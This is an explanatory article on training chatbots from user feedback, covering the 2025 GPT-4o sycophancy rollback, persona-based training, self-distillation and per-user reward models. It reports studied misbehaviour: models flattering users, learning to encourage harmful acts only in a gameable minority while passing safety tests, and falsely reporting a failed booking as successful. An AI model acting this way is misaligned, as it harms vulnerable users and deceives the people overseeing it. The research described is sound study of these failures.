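On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI added instructions to reduce the problem late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

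OpenAI has published two accounts of the cause. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, from May 2, is more detailed and more tentative. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial separately, and OpenAI thought each "may have played a part" in the combined result.

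OpenAI believed that the changes, including the new reward from thumbs ratings, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Neither account gives results for the same model trained without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

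The update had passed most of its checks, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which gave some users the new model and others the old one, people seemed to like the update. OpenAI judged A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training a model to earn approval can make it sycophantic and also improve its results on all three measures.

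Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this round of testing. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and similar behaviour as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, and acknowledged that one default personality could not suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

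### User signals after the rollback

In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It gave no details of how feedback was now weighted. OpenAI was still tracking whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it considered a sign that ChatGPT was useful, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

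OpenAI addressed sycophancy more directly in GPT-5, released the same month. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy in realistic conversations and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI still used user signals to train the router, which chooses which GPT-5 model answers. These signals included when users switched models and how often people preferred a reply, and the training data also included measured correctness.

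After some users found GPT-5 too formal, OpenAI changed its default tone. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's announcement that it was making the model warmer with small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. The person who wrote the post was annoyed to see "Great question!" in replies where it had not appeared before. The new default satisfied users who wanted a warmer model but made it worse for people like this one.

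Settings are one way to resolve that conflict. OpenAI added Professional, Candid and Quirky styles in November 2025. In December it added controls that let users ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*). OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) also recommends custom instructions, in which users describe themselves and how they want ChatGPT to respond.

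These settings let a person who dislikes the average style change it, even if most users prefer it. But that person has to find the settings and know what to ask for. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reports that OpenAI intends the controls to affect only tone and style. A chatbot can endorse a bad decision in a cool, professional tone, so turning down the warmth doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy.

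### Harm to a susceptible minority

A policy can also learn to treat users differently and still fail some of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model already trained for safety by its developers. They collected conversations that the simulated users rated especially high or low, then trained the model on them with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single replies marked good or bad. They repeated both steps until the ratings stopped rising.

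In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning a harmful reply could earn their approval. Their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and gave better ratings to sound advice.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and continued to give the others appropriate advice. It identified the gameable users from cues in their background. The effect also appeared when the researchers used cues other than descriptions of these users as gullible.

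Unlike the chatbot in the previous section's Pell Grant example, which could not identify the students who needed the information, this one could distinguish between users and gave each group the replies that group would approve of. This maximised the reward but harmed the people who most needed a different reply.

This kind of failure is hard to see in averages. If 2% of users are gameable and a model gives harmful encouragement to all of them and to nobody else, a random sample of 100 conversations will contain two harmful ones on average, and there is a 13% chance that it will contain none. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original.

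In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, which users could not see. Users tended to give a low rating if they heard about the error, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking at all.

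These experiments show what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real users would give it. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful advice. They argue that the result matters even if such people are rare, because the model learned harmful behavior when only 2% of simulated users rewarded it. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful in the same settings.

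Later evidence from deployed chatbots is less direct. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined how several chatbots respond to vulnerable users and inferred from their replies which responses each system favours. It found that over four weeks of conversations, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. For one type of distress, it also moved from challenging what users said to setting boundaries or referring them elsewhere. Exploratory comparisons suggested that psychologically high-risk users got less questioning and pushback, and that users with a strong bond to the chatbot got more accommodation. The study observed behaviour rather than training, so it does not show that user approval caused these patterns.

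Sycophancy also varies by topic. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's 2026 analysis of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from its chatbot, Claude. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### Limiting the weight of approval

The simplest way to limit these problems is to give user approval a small weight relative to other rewards. This helped in Meta's experiment, where cutting the heart weight from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the loss of helpfulness from 0.25 to 0.07 and stopped the repeated goodbyes. But replies containing "bye" still became almost three times as common, and safety violations were as frequent as at the higher weight.

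A stronger KL penalty limits sycophancy in the Sydney example, but it also limits improvements. Meta used a KL penalty in the run that produced the repeated goodbyes. Han and colleagues did not report runs with different penalty strengths, so their results do not show how much a stronger one would have helped.

Meta's researchers suggest counting the heart reward only when a response also has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then earn the reward at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting. They had not tried this when they published the study.

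A separate safety reward can counteract the approval reward when the two conflict. In Meta's runs, violations still rose from 11.4% to almost 13%. The safety reward probably prevented some harm, but how much is unknown without a run that left it out. Williams and colleagues instead mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even at up to 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on public safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

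Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty aimed at sycophancy itself. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = β × ln(average e^(reward/β) of agreeing replies / average e^(reward/β) of correcting replies)

If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. In the Sydney example the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the advantage of agreement and keeps the share of agreeing replies at 20%. They prove that this penalty produces the policy closest to the one ordinary training would have given, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one. They did not train a model with the penalty. In practice, developers would also need software that recognises when a user is wrong and when a reply agrees with them, and training could exploit that software's mistakes.

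The reward used to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5 is the closest large-scale example. Sycophancy fell by 69% to 75% on real traffic, which is encouraging, but OpenAI compared two models that differed in many other ways, so the reward may account for only part of the drop.

### Asking again after the outcome

Developers can also ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues trained a second shopping chatbot on ratings that the simulated customers gave after learning how their purchase had turned out. A language model simulated these outcomes, so the researchers didn't have to wait for real ones. If the chatbot falsely promised that a television had 8K resolution, the customer found out before rating the chatbot, so false promises no longer led to better ratings.

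The researchers had people use both chatbots:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test based on them would not have distinguished a chatbot that helped people from one that misled them.

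This is the best experimental evidence for delayed ratings, but the task suited them because each person had a definite requirement and the outcome showed whether the purchase met it. Advice about whether to leave a partner has no comparable check, and a simulated outcome would depend on the language model's assumptions about relationships. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of consequences would need other forms of simulation.

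With real users, developers would have to wait for the outcome and would face the credit assignment problem again. A reward model trained on pooled feedback would also still average people's different tastes.

### Tests that can stop a release

A sycophancy test might have stopped the April 2025 update if OpenAI had required one. The testers' doubts about that update proved more reliable than users' approval, and the episode led the company to promise that it would block releases over behaviour. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts on conversations with people in distress. It reported that this work led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards, and it published safety tests comparing the new model with the August version.

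The tests have to include the people training might have harmed. Williams and colleagues found that an LLM judge could recognise open encouragement of harmful behaviour when it read conversations like those used in training. It was less reliable at spotting subtle steering, such as talking a customer out of a booking.

The limit on harmful replies that blocks a release also has to apply to each group of users. If developers allow harmful replies in up to 5% of all conversations, a model that harms every member of a susceptible 2% of users will pass. Applying the same 5% limit to susceptible users alone would block it.

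## Training on what users say next

A user can explain in a follow-up message what was wrong with a reply and what they wanted instead. One person asked ChatGPT for a 2,000-word essay on political ideologies and wrote back, "i said 2000 + word". A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole essay, but developers can learn from this message that the essay was too short and how long it should have been.

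Reward models such as *WildReward* turn a message like this into a score, which discards what the user said about how to fix the reply. Researchers have found two ways to keep that information. One is to have a language model rewrite the reply as the user asked, then train on the original and the rewrite as a preference pair. The other is to have the model reprocess its own reply with the user's message in context and measure which words become less likely. Both methods need follow-ups that are clean enough to learn from, and researchers disagree about whether they are.

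### What people write to ChatGPT

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat by type:

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.5% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

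After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were retries with feedback. Satisfied users often leave, so long conversations are mostly with people who still haven't got what they wanted.

The "retry with feedback" category is broad, though. In one of the study's examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback because it shows which perspective the user values, but the user may have just been curious. Retries with feedback make up 36% of follow-ups, about twice the 17% that *WildReward* classed as negative in the same collection.

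The researchers also had a language model summarise how each user likes the chatbot to respond, in up to five points. They call this summary a persona. They then counted four common preferences among 5,000 randomly chosen users:

| Preference | Majority | Minority | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Expert level, 59.8% | Easy for beginners, 24.1% | 16.1% |
| Amount of information | Expansive, 49.9% | Concise, 36.0% | 14.1% |
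| Tone | Serious and formal, 84.5% | Casual and humorous, 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Structure | Clearly structured, 77.1% | Free-form, 9.1% | 13.8% |

Suppose one chatbot sides with the majority on all four preferences. If the preferences were independent, only 19% of users would want all four of its qualities, and 58% would have at least one clear preference that it goes against. The preferences probably overlap, so the chatbot would suit more people than this. But Gârbacea points out that the losses also fall repeatedly on the same people, since a user in the minority on several preferences gets a reply that is wrong in several ways.

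These labels come from users' messages rather than from asking users what they prefer. Someone who mostly asks about tax law may seem to prefer a serious tone just because their questions are serious.

### Rewrites and personas

Meta's method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), comes in two versions.

**User-guided rewrites** use the retries with feedback. A model revises its earlier reply in light of the user's follow-up. It is instructed to keep to roughly the same length unless the user asks for more, and to follow safety guidelines even if the user objects. The rewrite becomes the preferred reply in a pair, with the original as the rejected one.

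**User-based rewards** cover requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 replies to each request with the user's persona in its prompt. A reward model that is also given the persona scores them, and the best and worst replies form a pair. The researchers used an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, without training it on these users' reactions, so its only information about the user comes from the conversation and the persona.

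Both versions then train the policy with DPO, adding the persona p to every term:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺ | x, p) / π₀(y⁺ | x, p)) − log(π(y⁻ | x, p) / π₀(y⁻ | x, p))])

Here x is the conversation, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the starting policy. Training reduces the average of this loss over all users and pairs. Without p, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

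Suppose 70 users ask the chatbot to shorten an explanation and 30 ask it to lengthen the same one. Ordinary DPO gets 70 pairs in favour of the short version and 30 against. With β at 0.1, the best fit multiplies the odds of the short version by almost 4,800, so practically everyone gets it. If the model also receives a persona p, with "likes brief answers" for one group and "likes detail" for the other, the pairs no longer conflict, and training can make answers shorter for the first group and longer for the second. The persona gives the model part of the hidden context, but a user whose persona doesn't mention length is still pooled with everyone else.

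### How well Meta's method worked

Jin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B and kept only English-speaking users with 3 to 100 conversations and some meaningful feedback. The rewrites came from 1,268 people.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages and had Llama write new replies to them. As a result, a user's complaint may not apply to the new reply. The person who wrote "i said 2000 + word" was complaining about ChatGPT's essay, but the training pair would contain Llama's, which may have had a different fault.

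For the main test, the researchers held back the last five conversations of 100 users. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, read a persona based on each user's earlier conversations and chose between the new model's reply and ChatGPT's original one. The table shows how often the new model won, with and without a persona in its own prompt.

| Training | Fit to the user, no persona in prompt | Fit to the user, persona in prompt | Overall, persona in prompt |
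|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 38.2% | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| Replies regenerated without the feedback | 52.5% | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 52.7% | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| RLHI, user-guided rewrites | 54.6% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| RLHI, user-based rewards | 61.0% | 62.3% | 52.5% |

Adding a persona to the prompt improved the original Llama's fit by only 1.6 points. After training on rewrites, adding a persona improved the fit by 7.9 points, so the model had learned to use personas.

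Rewards that ignored the user, however, produced much of the improvement. They raised the fit from 38.2% to 52.7%, about 60% of the largest gain in the table. The model trained on user-based rewards fitted users almost as well without a persona as with one. It may have inferred each user's tastes from the conversation, or learned the serious, structured, expert style that most personas specify. Separate results for the 4.9% who like a casual tone would help distinguish these explanations, but the study reports only averages.

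Ten people also judged 50 turns each and preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They judged on behalf of WildChat users they had never met, and they did not compare RLHI with the model trained on rewards that ignore the user.

Tailoring rewards to individual users did not make the model worse on general tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, the length-adjusted score rose from 20.9% to 77.9% with user-based rewards and 77.0% with rewards that ignored the user. Training on rewrites reached only 35.2%.

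The researchers also varied parts of the method:

- **Filtering.** They normally dropped a rewrite if the reward model scored it below the original, and removed pairs that looked low in quality. Without these filters, rewrites improved the overall score on the per-user test by 2.5 points instead of 23.4. The reward model therefore has a large say in which users' corrections count.
- **Number of users.** Data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from ten.
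- **Type of training.** DPO worked better than training the model to imitate only the preferred replies.

WildChat had no suitable conversations about difficult mathematics, so the researchers simulated the users. They took 10,000 faulty solutions in which people had marked the wrong steps, and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Training on rewrites based on these comments, without personas, raised Llama's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The study has no comparison model trained on the same problems without the comments, so some of the gain may come from the extra mathematics training.

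### Rereading a reply in hindsight

The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* trains on the user's next message, without a rewrite or a reward model. For example, one user asked for YES or NO, got "YES, water is wet." and complained, "I said YES or NO only."

The software gives the model the same question again, this time with the complaint included as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the software calculates how likely each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) of the old answer would have been with this extra information. The advantage of a token is the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities:

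advantage = log(probability knowing the next message / original probability)

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. With invented probabilities, the start of the answer might look like this:

| Token | Original probability | Probability knowing the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
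| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

The comma gets most of the blame, because that is where the answer went beyond a bare "YES".

The researchers call this self-distillation. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, and here the teacher is the same model given the user's next message. On average, the update is the same as one that reduces the KL divergence between the student and the teacher.

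The method also handles messages that contain no feedback. When a user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout, so the exchange would hardly have changed the model. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, informal words such as "Hey" got strongly negative advantages.

The researchers argue that, under idealised assumptions, self-distillation raises the user's unstated reward. One assumption is that the model updates on the user's message by Bayes' rule. A model that did this literally would favour the faulty answer, because users are much more likely to reply "I said YES or NO only" to a full sentence than to a bare "YES". In practice, the prompt avoids this problem by presenting the message as guidance for a better answer. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theory does.

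Feedback may also work better when it addresses specific parts of the reply than when it supplies a different one. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, used the same kind of token comparison to train a small model on mathematics. When the teacher was given a step-by-step critique of the student's solution, the penalties fell mainly around the mistakes. When it was given a complete reference solution, they spread over almost the whole answer, even a correct one, because the reference was worded differently. Training with critiques led to higher average accuracy (35.8% against 30.6%), though on only 30 test problems. The critiques came from another model, not from users, but penalties might also spread across a whole reply when a user pastes in their own version of an email instead of saying what to change.

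### From general tests to individual users

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* tests self-distillation on 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. These conversations contained about 50,000 replies that were followed by another user message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies, so the four models in the experiment learned from complaints about other models' mistakes.

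| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B-SFT | Olmo3-7B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 34.3 → 35.2 | 50.4 → 51.8 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 80.2 → 80.4 |
| ArenaHard, hard maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 8.2 → 10.0 |
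| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 23.7 → 24.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most scores rose, usually by less than three points. The only clear decline was in Qwen3-4B's score on hard maths and coding, which fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The researchers suspect that smaller models are worse at working out what a follow-up implies. When trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead of the selected ones, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, to 50.7, but its score on hard maths and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

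These tests are not specific to any one user. To study personalisation, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on one simulated user at a time. A language model played a user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, and it commented briefly on each reply. A judge that was given the user's tastes preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. Training worked at least as well as putting a full description of the user's tastes in the original model's prompt.

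The model also soon reversed its style when the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges. In a longer run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones. One preference tested was a dislike of filler praise such as "Good question", which had irritated one ChatGPT user after the GPT-5 update.

A model would learn far more slowly from real users. The simulated user responded to every reply, had fixed tastes and never changed the subject. The developers in the Google study gave about eight signals each in nine weeks, so 50 signals would take more than a year at that rate. The same model, Qwen3-8B, served as both the user and the judge in the first experiment, and it may have detected what it classes as "casual" more easily than a person would.

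### Learning from purchases and complaints

Developers of shopping assistants can combine what customers write with what they buy. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, using logs from Jingyan, the shopping assistant of the Chinese retailer JD.com. They trained Qwen3-8B in two stages.

The first stage used about 6,300 sessions that ended in a purchase. For each request, the model wrote five answers, each with a ranked list of products. An answer scored 1 if the product the customer bought was at the top of the list, 0.63 if it was second, 0.29 if it was tenth and 0 if it was missing. Training favoured answers that scored above the average of the five.

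The second stage used self-distillation on what customers wrote during the conversation. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, sorted their responses into types and explained what had probably gone wrong. The teacher model received each customer response, its type and the explanation.

| Type of response | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit criticism | The customer points out that the assistant ignored a stated requirement | 673 |
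| Implicit deduction | The customer adds a requirement the assistant could have inferred | 5,413 |
| Pure negative feedback | The customer rejects the suggestions without explaining why | 1,987 |
| Comparative preference | The customer reveals a preference by comparing products | 176 |

The two kinds of feedback improved different things. The last column of the table shows how many of the problems customers raised DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the new answer to have solved, as a share of the total.

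| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Written feedback only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then written feedback | 42.1% | 60.2% |
| Written feedback, then purchases | 42.0% | 59.2% |

Zhang and colleagues recommend training on purchases first, but the evidence for that order is weak. The difference in solved problems is about eight of the 812 test cases.

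The ranking result is the more reliable of the two because it is based on recorded purchases. The same language model that explained the problems for training also judged whether the new answers solved them, and one of the study's examples gives some reason to doubt its judgment. A customer wanted clothes delivered the same day, and the original answer listed sets due to arrive the next day. The trained model again recommended sets from two of those brands, but told the customer that they were in stock and that items sold by JD.com itself could arrive by 30-minute express delivery. The judging model counted the problem as solved, although the original answer had given next-day delivery for sets from both brands.

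When a conversation ended without a purchase, the researchers used the ending itself as feedback. They classed that customer's ending as a complete rejection, although the customer had not complained and may have found the clothes too expensive or bought them elsewhere.

The assistant receives information about each customer, including recent preferences and a shopping memory. Nearly two thirds of the written feedback concerned requirements the assistant could have inferred from this information, the conversation or common sense. Training the shared model on this feedback could teach it to pay more attention to each customer's profile. The study did not test the model without the profile, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from personalization.

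### Shared weights, personas and separate copies

Detailed feedback doesn't protect a minority of users if all of it changes the same weights. Suppose 70 of 100 users want a short answer, 30 want a long one, and anyone who gets the wrong kind complains. If every complaint counts equally and the model cannot tell the users apart, training favours short answers for everyone, because they draw 30 complaints instead of 70. This happens even if those 30 users explain clearly what they want.

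A persona lets a shared model give both kinds of answer, but it has to be accurate. If personas are right about the preference 80% of the time, there are 20 complaints. At 70%, there are 30, no better than ignoring the personas. The accuracy needed depends on how evenly users are split. Among the WildChat users with a clear preference about the amount of information, 58% wanted more, so a persona only has to be right more than 58% of the time to beat giving everyone the majority's choice. On tone, it would have to be right about 95% of the time. Guessing tone from a few messages could easily do more harm than good, unless a wrong tone bothers the minority much more than the majority.

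A shared model can also learn to use information about people who were not in its training data. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) combined self-distillation with a list of guesses about each user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5. The software revises the list as evidence comes in, and both the student and the teacher receive it. For users outside the training data, a judge preferred the trained models to the original ones in 63% to 72% of comparisons, depending on the model. Self-distillation with the raw conversation history instead of the list achieved 57% to 72%, so the guesses helped one model considerably and another not at all.

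Training a separate copy of the model for each user avoids the conflict, since nobody else's complaints can change that user's copy. In the self-distillation experiment, each simulated user had their own copy. But each copy learns only from its own user, and a full copy of even a 4-billion-parameter model takes up about 8 gigabytes.

In one experiment, sharing helped. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated three users of the personal assistant OpenClaw. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The paper measured how many sessions each user needed before the assistant's first reply suited them three times in a row.

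| User | Shared model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 19.2 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 |
| Average | 10.3 | 15.0 |

This is consistent with the example of the short and long answers, because the three users had different tasks. The model could tell from a request to grade homework that the reply should be detailed, without knowing who was asking. The shared model also updated after every 16 examples from any of the three users, so it had probably been updated more times by a given session. Wang and colleagues did not test users who wanted opposite replies to the same request.

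Their experiment also compared training on grades with training on written corrections. A reward model graded each reply as good, bad or neutral from the user's reaction, and turned any correction into a short hint for self-distillation. The shared model needed 14.1 sessions with the grades alone, 29.7 with the hints alone and 10.3 with both. A hint contains more information than a grade, but many reactions don't include a correction that could become a hint. Developers who train only on corrections therefore miss much of the feedback in users' messages.

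Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, tried a middle option between one shared model and a copy for each user. They kept the main model fixed and trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each preference, including warm, impersonal, concise and thorough replies. Each adapter learned from a language model's critiques of its replies. Training the adapters separately kept feedback favouring warmth from conflicting with feedback favouring an impersonal tone. A separate program, the router, read each request and chose an adapter or a combination.

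An LLM judge preferred this system to any single adapter used for everyone. It also won 61.7% of comparisons with a system that used the same router but described the chosen style in the prompt instead of using an adapter. Combining adapters was less reliable, and the mixture of warm and thorough did slightly worse than the thorough adapter alone.

The researchers had rewritten each test request to state the user's preference, as in "Keep it friendly and short, please!" Users who never mention what they like are harder to serve. A second experiment came closer to that situation, with simulated students who preferred either direct explanations or guiding questions and changed their preference partway through the lesson. The router had to detect the change from their replies. The students had no objection to 76.7% of the tutor's turns, compared with 79.2% when the system knew about the switch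 in advance. But the system had no adapter for a student who wanted something else, such as more worked examples from football.

Keeping preferences separate also removes a safeguard, because one person's demand for flattery has little effect on a shared model but can have its full effect on a personal copy or persona. Hwang and colleagues warn that a model may treat a user's preferences as a reason to agree with the user's beliefs, and become more agreeable with every exchange. They recommend that personalised systems adapt to how a user likes answers presented without endorsing the user's claims. Meta's method includes an instruction to keep rewrites safe whatever the user asks, which serves a similar purpose. But the self-distillation researchers acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish a reasonable correction from an attempt to make the model misbehave.

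## Learning a reward model for each user

Developers can also adapt the reward to each user, rather than adapting the chatbot through personas or separate copies. The same reply can then score high for one user and low for another. The chatbot writes several replies, and each user sees the one with the highest score for them, so developers don't have to retrain the chatbot for every person.

A reward model trained only on one user's handful of comparisons will overfit, learning accidents of those few examples. A model trained on everyone has plenty of data but averages people's tastes. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports both kinds of failure. When the task was writing product reviews, reward models trained on individual users chose worse drafts than a model trained on the whole population. On a different task, the population-wide model chose no better than chance.

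Researchers therefore share most of the reward model among all users and infer only a small part from each person's choices. They do this in four main ways.

### Shared features with personal weights

The simplest method describes every reply by a short list of features and gives each user a weight for each feature:

r(x, y) for user i = φ(x, y) · θᵢ

Here x is the conversation, y is the reply, φ is the list of feature values and θᵢ is user i's list of weights. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Everyone's data help train φ, so one user's choices only have to determine the few weights in θᵢ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that user i prefers reply A to reply B is σ((φ(A) − φ(B)) · θᵢ).

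Versions of this method differ in the weights they allow. LoRe (2025) requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) instead writes each user's weights as the population's weights plus a personal deviation, which can be negative. Training penalises large deviations, which keeps the weights of users who have made few choices close to the population's.

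Negative weights matter when people want opposite things. In a simulation with 60 users, LoRe with one feature predicted 51% of choices, because it could not represent a person who disliked what another liked. Eldagla and colleagues' method, also with one feature, predicted 89%.

### Four choices by one user

Suppose there are two features. Brevity is 1 for a brief reply and 0 for a long one, and formality is 1 for a formal reply and 0 for a casual one. The population's weights are 0.2 for brevity and 1.0 for formality, so a long, formal reply scores 1.0 and a brief, casual one scores 0.2.

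A new user starts with these weights and makes four choices. The software updates the weights once:

new weights = old weights + 0.5 × sum of [(1 − predicted chance of the choice) × (features of the chosen reply − features of the rejected reply)]

The 0.5 is the step size. A choice that the old weights made unlikely changes them more than an expected one.

| The user's choice | Predicted chance | Change in brevity weight | Change in formality weight |
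|---|---|---|---|
| Brief over long, both formal | 55% | +0.23 | 0 |
| Brief over long, both casual | 55% | +0.23 | 0 |
| Casual over formal, both brief | 27% | 0 | −0.37 |
| Casual over formal, both long | 27% | 0 | −0.37 |

The new weights are 0.65 for brevity and 0.27 for formality. The brief, casual reply now leads by 0.65 to 0.27, so the ranking has reversed.

Suppose the user taps the wrong button on the last choice, and the software records formal over casual. That choice raises the formality weight by 0.13 instead of lowering it by 0.37, and the final weight is 0.77. The long, formal reply ranks first again, by 0.77 to 0.65. An error in any one of the other three choices would have the same effect. If each recorded choice has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are right is only 41%.

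With a step size of 1, the weights would be 1.10 and 0.54, so this user's ranking would be correct despite the error. But the same four records could come from someone else who prefers formal replies and had one of those choices recorded wrongly. The larger step would give that person the wrong ranking. We can't tell from the four choices alone which of the two people made them.

### Learning where to start

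The population's weights are a natural starting point, but another one might lead to better predictions after a single update. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use meta-learning to find it. Meta-learning trains a model to adapt well to new tasks, and here each user is a task. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), repeats four steps:

1. Take a user's choices and set aside 10% for adapting the weights.
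2. Update the weights on those choices, starting from shared weights θ₀: θᵢ = θ₀ − α × gradient of the user's loss at θ₀. This is the same kind of update as in the brevity example, with α as the step size.
3. Use the updated weights to predict the user's other choices.
4. Adjust θ₀ and the shared features so that these predictions would have been better.

The last step gives more weight to users whose choices the model predicted badly. Otherwise, training could improve average performance by serving typical users and neglecting the rest.

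Cai and colleagues used only two features, and adding more barely helped. When they trained each user's weights without meta-learning, accuracy on a dataset of real people fell from 64.8% to 63.1%.

### Inferring a hidden user variable

Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024. It doesn't fit weights to a new user at all. A network called an encoder processes the user's past choices, C, and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, z, which stands for the user's tastes. The reward model takes z as an extra input. Training adjusts both networks to maximise:

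average of log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)) − β × KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z))

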